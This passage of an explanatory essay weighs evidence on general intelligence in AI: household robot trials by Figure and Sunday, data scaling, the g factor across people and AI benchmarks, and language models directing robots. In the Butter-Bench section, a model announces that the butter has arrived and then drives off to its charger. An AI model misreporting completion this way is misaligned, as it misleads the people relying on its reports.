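The robot then has to anticipate how the cloth will move. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains that robots struggle with how unpredictably fabric crumples and creases. Lifting one corner may bring up a neat edge or drag the next towel off the pile. The robot's fingers have to pinch one layer of cloth instead of two, and hold it firmly enough to pull but loosely enough to slide along the hem.

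*Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, by the Californian company Figure, describes how the company's humanoid robot traced an edge with its thumb, pinched the corners and untangled towels before folding them. When it picked up several towels at once, it put the extra ones back, which it could do only because its control system responded to the mistake.

In *π0.5* (2025), its announcement of a new model, the robotics company Physical Intelligence said the biggest challenge in robotics is getting even a simple task right in a new setting or with new objects. It considered this harder than feats of agility or dexterity. In an unfamiliar home, for example, the table may be lower or more slippery than any the robot has used, and a sofa may stand in the way.

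### How a vision-language-action model controls a robot

Most new household robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towels", and outputs robot movements. A more traditional program would build an explicit model of the towel and calculate how to move it. The robotics company Figure considers explicit models of cloth unreliable, so its network converts images directly into motor commands.

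Engineers train these networks largely by imitation. A person does the chore, either by driving the robot or by wearing sensors, while a computer records the images and the movements. For each image o and instruction l, the network predicts an action π(o, l). Training then reduces the average gap between that prediction and the action a that the person took:

loss = average of |a − π(o, l)|².

While the robot works, the network receives a new image and predicts the next movement many times a second. This lets the robot recover from a mistake without a separate program for detecting mistakes. If a corner of the towel slips out of its fingers, the next image shows the dropped corner, and the network outputs roughly what people did after dropping one. But if the training data contained no such slips, the network predicts the next movement poorly, which can leave the towel in a position even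 less like those in the training data and make the following prediction worse.

Interpreting a scene takes longer than correcting a grip, so Figure's *Helix* splits the work between two networks. A slow one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one turns the result into motor commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network for balance and whole-body movement. This network learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and from practice in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

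LeCun recommends planning by trying out actions in a model of the world. A network that only imitates does not do this, but some developers are moving in his direction. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) introduces LingBot-VLA 2.0, which is trained to predict how the scene will change as well as the next movement.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure published the largest test so far of robots doing several chores in unfamiliar homes. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, to work there "without any new training". Park's Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the test's rules and counts.

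The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. It got no partial credit. Missing one toy counted as a failure, as did any trial that a person had to stop for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy and three for each towel.

Figure also tested a second version of the system. Both versions had the same architecture and the same training on the three chores, but only one had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing ordinary activities.

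| Chore | Without Index | With Index | Implied success per object, with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

Figure's announcement rounds the total without Index up to 9%, although the counts give 8.3%.

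The last column is calculated, not measured by Figure. If a chore involves n objects and the robot succeeds with each independently with probability p, it completes the chore with probability p^n. A robot that completes 40% of trials with 14 toys therefore handles each toy correctly about 94% of the time, since 0.94^14 is roughly 0.4. For the bed, the calculation counts two pillows and two sides of the duvet. The robot was much better at single steps than the figure of 56% suggests, but most adults could put away all 14 toys.

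The trial had some strengths. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for each chore. Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind. None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, so the improvement did not come from filling it with recordings of those chores.

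GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with 237 successes in homes the robot had never entered, unless Figure's account of the trial is wrong. It is fair, though, to object that the trial used new homes and objects but no new chores. Figure had trained the robot on each chore in other places, and it used a separately adjusted version of the model for each one. The trial therefore did not test whether the robot could do a job the first time someone asks, as LeCun's ten-year-old can.

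### Sunday's laundry trials

Sunday, another Californian company, concentrated on one chore, folding clothes. Its robot, Memo, has wheels, two arms and an extending spine. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), published in July, reports that Memo folded a garment and added it to a stack without human help in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%), all in homes that were new to the robot. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds, and the company's annotators gave the folds an average of 4.72 stars out of 5.

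Sunday scored attempts at folding nine types of garment, such as shirts, trousers and leggings, in many sizes. It did not score towels, though Memo folded one in a demonstration, or socks and underwear, which people usually pair or sort instead of folding. Memo was least reliable with blouses, succeeding in 18 of 19 attempts. Sunday suspects that their light fabric gives the robot few stable features to grasp and line up.

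Memo failed with about 1 garment in 110, compared with about 1 towel in 9 for Figure's robot by the calculation above. This 12-fold difference doesn't measure how much better Memo's control system is, because Figure's robot had to walk around and balance on two legs while Memo worked beside a bed, and the two companies defined success differently.

In the autumn, the company Sunday sent its robot Memo to 20 households from its waiting list. Zhou (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo carried out 121 folding sessions over several weeks and handled 1,860 garments. The company said that Memo worked without remote control for 99.8% of its working time and that no hardware broke down.

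The 99.8% is the share of time Memo worked without a person taking over, not its success rate. A robot that failed every fold would still score 100% if nobody took over. Still, people rarely stepped in. If each garment took as long as in July, the 1,860 garments took about 72 hours, and people were in control for 0.2% of that, or roughly nine minutes. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there were at least three. If Memo was also as reliable as in July, it would have completed a typical session of 15 garments without a failed fold about 87% of the time.

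All these figures come from the companies that make the robots. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026) praises Sunday for publishing its error margins but calls the July result "self-graded homework", because the company chose the homes and the chore and did the scoring. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* sets a better standard. It compares robot control systems in 1,800 real-world trials, assigned at random and run blind, and publishes the raw results. Systems that had first learned many tasks succeeded more often and were more robust than systems trained on one. This supports the companies' claim that broad training helps, but does not confirm their success rates.

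### Why folding laundry has become a weaker test

Robot companies had practical reasons to start with laundry. iFeng's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) quotes the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who points out that a dropped garment usually isn't damaged. Matei Ciocarlie, a mechanical engineer at Columbia University, calls the home the ultimate unstructured environment, full of furniture, pets and children. Folding avoids much of this because the robot can stay in one spot while people bring it the clothes.

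The French company Gobano Robotics narrowed the task further with a machine that only folds towels, a skill too limited to make it generally intelligent. The company ran it for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports the company's claim of a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's output.

Folding laundry may therefore be losing its value as evidence of general intelligence, as chess did. In the invented example near the beginning, success at a chore was strong evidence because a narrow system had only a 5% chance of it. For folding clothes, 5% now looks far too low, even in unfamiliar homes. Failure at folding also becomes less informative about generality, since it may only mean that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

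A system that could do many chores without specific training would still provide strong evidence of general intelligence. Sunday says the same base model is learning to vacuum, organise toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but the company had not tested any of these to the same standard by July. It also argues that doing a few chores reliably can be more useful than doing everything with 60% reliability. That is sensible for a business, but robots built this way will look less general than they could be.

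The coffee test, by contrast, is a single attempt in an unfamiliar house that requires speech, exploration and several kinds of handling. Memo is learning to prepare coffee, which is only one step of the test.

### Self-driving cars

AI can master at least one demanding physical skill, driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Its researchers found that, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This too is a company's own figure, but the cars drive on public roads, and Waymo has to report crashes to regulators.

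This record is consistent with LeCun's complaint that no car drives itself in all conditions, because Waymo chooses where to operate and maps the streets in detail first. When the software can't determine what to do, it can also request advice from remote staff, though they don't steer the car. A good human driver can drive an unfamiliar rental car in another country within an hour of arriving.

Driving is also easier than housework, partly because a driver controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking, and tries to avoid touching anything. A household robot has to control dozens of joints, and nearly everything useful it does involves contact. The success of self-driving cars is therefore evidence that machines can cope with some of the physical world, but only weak evidence that they will soon be able to clean a kitchen. Driving well doesn't make the cars generally intelligent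 either, because they may be unable to do anything else.

### Whether the robot's body is to blame

A robot may fail at a chore because its control system chose a bad movement, its hands couldn't carry out a good one, or it had too little practice. Having a person control the robot remotely, known as teleoperation, can help separate these causes, as it could in the coffee test, because the person uses the same cameras, arms and grippers as the AI.

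Some household robots already work this way, with a person controlling them remotely. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that a woman in San Francisco tried one, a humanoid housekeeper that Tau Robotics rents out for $30 an hour, and thought it did a solid job. DeGeurin describes another, a home robot called Neo, which attempts laundry and other chores while its operator wears a virtual-reality headset.

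These cases suggest that robots' bodies can do more housework than their control systems can manage. But neither report gives success rates, and a customer's satisfaction doesn't show how often the robot succeeded. A company may also use operators for safety, or to gather training data, even when the AI could do the job. In a proper comparison, a person and an AI system would attempt the same chores with the same robot and the same time limits. If the person completed 95% of the trials and the AI 56%, the robot's body would have made the chore impossible in at most 5% of trials, so most of the AI's failures would be due to poor control or too little practice.

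If the person controlling the robot failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because operators have to cope with delays and awkward controls and usually can't feel what the robot touches. RoboHorizon's *Sunday AI Skips Robot Puppets, Teaches Chores by Hand* (2025) gives the example of fitting a wine glass into a dishwasher rack, where a person needs to feel how hard to push. Sunday therefore records human movements with special gloves instead of driving robots remotely.

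Many engineers collect training data by teleoperation, and every successful demonstration shows that the robot's body can do the task at least once. But they seldom publish how often the operators failed, so these recordings can't show how reliable a robot would be with better control.

### What happens when only the training changes

Sunday's experiments give better measurements than the reports of remote-controlled housekeepers. Sunday kept the robot the same and varied how much of its human data the model learned from before a final round of training on folding. It then tested each version in rooms like those used in that round and in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar clothes.

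| Share of human data used | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so small differences mean little. In the first row, without the human data, Memo folded clothes almost perfectly where it had practised and nearly always failed elsewhere. Poor hands cannot explain those failures, because Memo succeeded everywhere with the same hands once the model had more data.

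Figure's comparison leads to a similar conclusion for its three chores. With the same robot, learning from Index raised the success rate by 48 percentage points, so at least 48 failures per 100 attempts were not caused by the robot's body. The trial does not show why 44% of attempts still failed. Slippery fingers, poor decisions or a lack of practice could each explain some of those failures.

Too little practice, unlike clumsy hands, is only a partial excuse for the AI. A person who can fold shirts at home can fold them in a hotel without practising in hundreds of other rooms first. If a robot needs that practice, its learning is less efficient than a person's, which on Chollet's definition makes it less intelligent. The 14% success rate therefore shows a weakness in the controller, even though more data removed it.

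The quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. When Sunday trained its Memo robot on an eighth of the company's data, the robot succeeded 75.6% of the time with the best recordings and 43.8% of the time with a uniform sample. An estimate of how many hours of data a robot needs can therefore be badly wrong if it ignores the quality of the recordings.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In a 2025 essay, Brooks predicted that humanoid robots would not learn real dexterity from videos of people, because video leaves out what the hands feel. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds, but needed about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips.

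Robot hands have a poorer sense of touch than human hands, though they are improving. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that the fingertips of Figure's latest robot can detect a force of three grams and that its palms contain cameras. Human skin provides far more than one sensitive reading at each fingertip, including where the pressure is and whether an object has begun to slip.

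The laundry trials do not refute Brooks. Gripping a shirt too hard does not crush it, so a robot folding laundry can use vision to compensate for poor touch. Buttoning the shirt, peeling an egg, or loosening a tight lid without breaking the jar would be a harder test. Sunday's success also came from people wearing sensors, so it is not an example of learning from video alone.

In the match experiment, numb fingers slowed the person down but didn't stop them from lighting the match. Someone who has spent decades handling things can use sight and memory to make up for missing touch. Memo is also slow, since most people fold a T-shirt in far less than two minutes, and poor touch could be one of the reasons. If touch mainly affects speed, poor hands may do little more than slow a robot down, and they don't explain why a robot chooses the wrong cupboard. But if a robot needs touch to learn in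 the first place, as Brooks suggests, poor hands could also be the reason for poor control. Teleoperation can't rule this out, because the human operator learned with good hands.

### How much practice robots need

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) tested how robots improve with more training data. It trained versions of a model called LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings from real two-armed robots. Success rates rose throughout this range and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours. Six months later, the model's successor was trained on about 60,000 hours, made up of 50,000 hours from robots and 10,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people, but *From Foundation to Application* still describes the difference between laboratory and real-world conditions as an obstacle to using such models.

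Figure measured a similar trend with human recordings, over an eightfold range of data. Tencent Technology reports that each doubling of the data reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next action, and that results from the smaller datasets predicted the error for the largest to four decimal places. Better predictions should help with chores, but a small average error may still leave many failed trials, because one bad movement can ruin a bed that the robot has otherwise made well.

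LeCun's teenager learns to drive with much less practice. California, for example, requires new drivers under 18 to practise for 50 hours with an adult. The LingBot experiment used 60 to 400 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the robots were learning many tasks and the teenager only one. A 16-year-old has also spent about 88,000 waking hours, at 15 hours a day, seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, which is more experience than the robot model had.

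Other systems can learn from much more data. Fox reports that people add about 35 minutes of recordings to Index every second, or 50,400 hours a day. At that rate, Index takes less than two days to gain as many hours as the teenager has been awake. A model that learned from one week of those recordings would have about four times as many hours as the teenager. The hours are not equivalent, because the teenager chose what to try and felt the results, while the model received recordings of other people's actions.

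It may be fairer to compare how much extra practice each learner needs for something new. Sunday gave four copies of its trained model one demonstration each of a different way to fold a garment. All four then used their new technique on a garment that was not part of this training. Few teenagers would need less instruction. But the model could already fold clothes, so the task was more like showing an experienced driver how to park in a tighter space than teaching a beginner to drive, which is what LeCun's claim is about. To test that, Sunday could choose a chore missing from all of Memo's training data and measure how many hours of practice Memo needs before it can do the chore in a stranger's home.

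## Whether mathematical and physical abilities go together

Solving a mathematical problem or tidying a kitchen is evidence of general intelligence only if those who can do it also tend to do well at other things. Psychologists have measured correlations between people's abilities for more than a century. The evidence for AI is recent, and very little of it covers physical tasks.

### How statisticians extract g

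In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have since found this pattern in many sets of tests, populations and cultures. The common factor behind this pattern is called g, and it is at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

An invented table of correlations illustrates the method. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

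| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Finger dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Pattern puzzles** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Finger dexterity** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A statistician first converts each person's score on each test into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The next step is to find the weighted total

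G = v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 + v_3 z_3 + v_4 z_4

that varies most from person to person, using weights whose squares add up to 1. If R is the table of correlations, these weights satisfy Rv = λv for the largest possible λ. Dividing λ by the number of tests gives the share of all the variation in scores that G captures. Here λ is about 2.11, so G captures 2.11/4, or 53%. It has a correlation of 0.80 with each of the three mental tests and 0.43 with dexterity. In real sets of mental tests, according to Krakauer, the share is typically 40% to 60%. This method is principal component analysis, a simpler relative of the factor analysis that psychologists often use.

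The result depends on the choice of tests. With three dexterity tests and one arithmetic test, and the same pattern of correlations, G would correlate at 0.80 with dexterity and only 0.43 with arithmetic. Real versions of g are more stable than this example suggests. Krakauer cites research in which independently built sets of tests gave versions of g that correlated above 0.95. But those were mental tests, so we can't infer from them what factor a set of household chores would produce.

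A common factor also need not be a single ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests would correlate if they drew on overlapping sets of small mental processes. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, and each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of 25/50 = 0.5, although no process is used in every test. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn mathematics. If either theory is right, what connects the abilities in people may be missing from a machine.

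### Mathematics and motor skill in people

Mathematics is one of the school subjects most closely related to g. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English schoolchildren. They estimated g from reasoning tests taken at age 11 and compared it with exam results at 16. Differences in g accounted for 59% of the variation in mathematics results (a correlation of about 0.77), but only 18% in art and design. The reasoning tests included problems with numbers, which probably raised the figure for mathematics a little.

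Motor skill is much less closely related to g. Correlations between dexterity tests and reasoning tests vary with the task and the age group but are usually weak, often around 0.2 or 0.3. With a correlation of 0.2, people three standard deviations above average in arithmetic would average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in dexterity. The correlation tends to be stronger when people are learning a complicated task and still have to think about each step.

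We can nevertheless be almost certain that a professional mathematician can clear a table, because nearly every adult can. Knowing that the person is a mathematician adds little to our confidence. A correlation between mathematical and physical abilities describes how people differ, and people hardly differ in whether they can do such a simple chore. We have no such background knowledge about a machine, so a proof it produced would have to provide nearly all of the evidence that it can do chores.

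Brain injuries show that a person can also lose one of these abilities and keep the other. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues described a woman who could not deal with numbers above four after a stroke, although her language and reasoning were largely intact. Other stroke patients develop apraxia, in which they can no longer use a comb or a toothbrush properly even though their muscles work. Apraxia can occur without a general loss of intelligence.

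Savants have an outstanding skill alongside serious disabilities. Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books and could name the day of the week for almost any date, but he couldn't button his clothes or do ordinary chores. His case shows that, even in a person, exceptional skill with numbers is not sufficient evidence of everyday competence. Calendar calculation is far from research mathematics, though, so the case doesn't show that someone could prove theorems without that competence.

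These cases are compatible with strong correlations between abilities among healthy people. Tall people tend to have both long arms and long legs, but someone who loses an arm keeps both legs. Reynolds makes a similar distinction between the mechanisms that link abilities within one person and the schooling and culture that make them occur together across a population.

### Why a correlation may not carry over to machines

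A correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is a fairly good indicator of reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among adults, the same two measures are almost unrelated, because age no longer connects them.

Mathematics could be a good indicator of general intelligence in people and a poor one in machines. Growing up and going to school link people's abilities, but a developer can train an AI system on millions of mathematical problems without ever having it handle a physical object. Researchers therefore need to measure whether mathematical ability goes with other abilities in AI systems, because they can't infer it from the human figure of 0.77.

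### The Rise and Fall of G in AGI

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the methods of intelligence research to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers had not run every benchmark on every model, so 58% of the scores were missing.

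The main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor, which Krakauer calls G, accounted for 90% of the variation, much more than g does in people. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 correlations between pairs were positive, with an average of 0.82, but the correlation between programming and a harder test of general knowledge was only 0.04.

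The figure is high partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. A model's release date works like a child's age in the shoe size example, and it accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date and analysed what was left. All the correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and G still captured 77%. So models that were good at mathematics for their time also tended to be good at science and programming for their time.

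The "fall" in the title comes from comparing periods. The table uses four benchmarks, without the science test.

| Period | Models | Share of variation that G captures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

With all five benchmarks included, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers moving from a shared recipe of larger networks and more data to specialising in areas such as long chains of reasoning and tool use.

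The evidence for a fall is weak. Four models are too few to test whether a second factor had appeared, as Krakauer acknowledges, and no second factor passed the statistical test in any earlier period. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation in scores, which would lower the correlations even if no model had specialised.

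Krakauer also removed G, found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing G produces negative correlations almost automatically. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in G, so removing it is much like subtracting the model's average from each of its scores. The resulting differences must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 even without any real trade-off, and Krakauer found −0.24.

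Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). This suggests that difficult mathematics is related to other difficult written reasoning. None of the five benchmarks involves physical control, so the study does not show whether G extends to chores.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

Epoch AI goes a step further and gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b. With a slope a_b for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, the expected score is

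1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%.

When the slopes are positive, the formula predicts that the model with the higher capability will do better on every benchmark. It cannot represent a system that is better than another at proofs but worse at chores, so one of those two results would count as a prediction error.

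Epoch AI has some justification for using one scale. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between categories of benchmark (0.68) as within them (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a possible second factor, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps also at mathematics.

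Other researchers have found either one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these disagreements mainly to the changing population of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models. The tests include chess puzzles, research-level mathematics and software repair, which a model can do on a computer without a robot. A high score on the index is therefore not direct evidence of a model's ability to do chores. Adding one robot test would not change this much. If almost every language model failed it, the formula would assign it a very high difficulty, treating tidying a kitchen as a harder task of the same kind as the others. AI progress may turn out to follow that single scale, but the index is built on that assumption and does not test it.

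### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

Researchers can go beyond correlation by training a model on mathematics alone and seeing what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter model in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. They trained another by reinforcement learning, giving it only the problems and rewarding correct final answers.

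| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Science, programming, planning and medicine | Conversation, instructions and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The figures are average percentages over four benchmarks in each group. (The 51.0 comes from the four individual scores, because the average of 60.0 printed in the paper doesn't match them.)

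The two trained copies ended up almost equally good at mathematics. But the copy that had imitated solutions became much worse at answering ordinary questions and following instructions, while the copy that had learned from rewards improved. This difference could not be seen from their mathematics scores alone. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 existing models: those trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred their gains better to other tasks.

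The improvement from rewards was also uneven. About two thirds of the gain in the middle group came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Because the model started so low, part of that rise may come from learning how to present an answer. On medical questions, the model gained less than three points. These results support some transfer from mathematics to other reasoning, at least in a small model from 2025, but every test was in text.

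### Whether better general models make better robot controllers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing physical tasks in *VLM4VLA*. They turned nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, into robot controllers by adding less than 1% new parameters to each and training it on recorded robot movements. If general ability carries over to physical control, the models that answer questions best should make the best controllers.

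The controllers' ranking closely followed general ability on one of three simulated tests, Calvin, in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row. The best controller completed an average of 4.14 tasks and the worst 3.10. There was no apparent relationship on the other two tests. KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on one of the other tests with 60.4%, while a model about 19 times its size scored 44.8%.

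Chance may explain some of this. On the test that KosMos-2 won, each controller had only 96 attempts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The third test had 500 attempts per controller, and KosMos-2 still beat the largest model by 55.0% to 46.8%.

General training on images and text still helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same controller design from scratch, its Calvin result fell from 4.06 tasks to 1.77. But among models that have already had this training, those better at answering questions are not reliably better at moving things.

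Vision seems to be the main obstacle. Freezing the image-processing part of one controller's network during training on robot data cut its success rate from 46.8% to 25.5%, while freezing the part that represents words made little difference. Extra training on questions about distances and positions didn't help. A model can correctly answer that a cup is left of a plate without extracting the finer detail needed to control a gripper. These controllers did not lack the ability to reason in words, which is the ability mathematics relies on most.

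### Language models in charge of robots

A language model can also direct a robot without controlling its movements itself, by writing programs or sending commands to software that moves the joints. This separates deciding what to do from moving well, two abilities that the household robot trials mostly tested together.

Anthropic's trials with robot dogs show how much a model can do through code. In *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees, eight people in all and none of them robotics experts, tried to program the robots to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same work without a human team. It took under 10 minutes on the four of these tasks that both human teams had completed, which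 included connecting to the robot's camera and writing a program to steer it. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes for those four tasks, and the team without it 361.

Like both human teams, the model then failed to make the robot fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball but could not nudge the ball accurately. People using a hand controller managed this after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics, so the faster programming is an example of general progress carrying over to work with a physical machine. It is much weaker evidence of physical skill, because most of the work was programming.

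Models do far worse when they have to guide the movements themselves. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested 12 language models on several robots, mostly in simulation. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time when moving a robot arm step by step on kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could mark a point on the camera image and read off the distance to it. Much of its difficulty was evidently in locating things precisely.

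The language models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model that could already move the arm. Yet on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the supervisors overruled good movements. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do alone, some of the language models helped it succeed occasionally.

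Poor motor control can't explain all of the failures. Berman and colleagues also had models steer a real robot dog whose own software handled the walking. None of the models could complete a loop of the office corridors using the camera. They missed openings or wrongly concluded that they had turned a corner. In another trial, a model steered the robot towards a reflection of its target in a glass door.

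*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people did with the same controls as the language model, which Berman and colleagues did not. The robot, a wheeled base with no arms, had to help deliver butter in an office. The model could drive it, take photographs, consult a map and send messages. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout operated the robot with the same tools.

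| Task | Best result by any of six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route as a series of short moves | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

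Averaged over the tasks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40% and the people 95%. Physical limits like those of paralysis cannot explain this gap, because the people had no better hands or wheels than the models. Many of the mistakes were failures of ordinary judgement. For example, one model announced that the butter had arrived, then drove back to its charger six seconds later. Some successes were also doubtful. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60% score for route planning to luck, because the robot had drifted round a corner after repeated failed moves.

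Each of the six models, all from 2025, had only five attempts at each task. Neither *Butter-Bench* nor Berman and colleagues tested the models behind the famous proofs of 2026, so these trials don't show that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would also fail to wait for someone to collect the butter.

Successive AI models have improved at both mathematics and robot control. On a combined score that Berman and colleagues devised, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and the newer Mythos Preview got 0.389. But the two abilities could have improved over the same period without being connected. A better test is to change how long a single model reasons before it acts, because extra reasoning is one of the main ways to improve a model's mathematics. For most models, extra reasoning made little difference to robot control, and sometimes it made the results worse. Mythos Preview was an exception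 when it steered a walking robot through mazes and other courses. Its score rose from 40 out of 100 at the lowest reasoning setting to 54 at the highest. In that model, at least, some of what helps with proofs also seems to help with navigation.

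## What the main standards for AGI say of the systems of late 2026

Researchers have not settled how mathematical and physical abilities are connected, but people already use several standards to decide whether a system counts as AGI, and these standards give different results for the same systems. By November 2026 the leading language models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

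### OpenAI's definition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Mathematics counts here only as paid work. Few people earn a living by proving theorems, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis hardly brings a system closer to this standard. Manual work counts for much more, because the definition isn't limited to desk work.

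Whether a system without a body could qualify depends on how much of the economy's work is physical. If the share were one third, a figure chosen only for illustration, the system would have to outperform people at more than three quarters of the remaining work, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. If the share were half or more, the system could not qualify. The charter gives no method for measuring the share, and counting hours could give a different answer from counting wages.

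Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues object to economic standards of this kind because they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Under that definition, a system's proof of a famous theorem would matter much more than its failure to make a bed. OpenAI may now care less about the term, since heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that principles published in April by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

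### The Remote Labor Index

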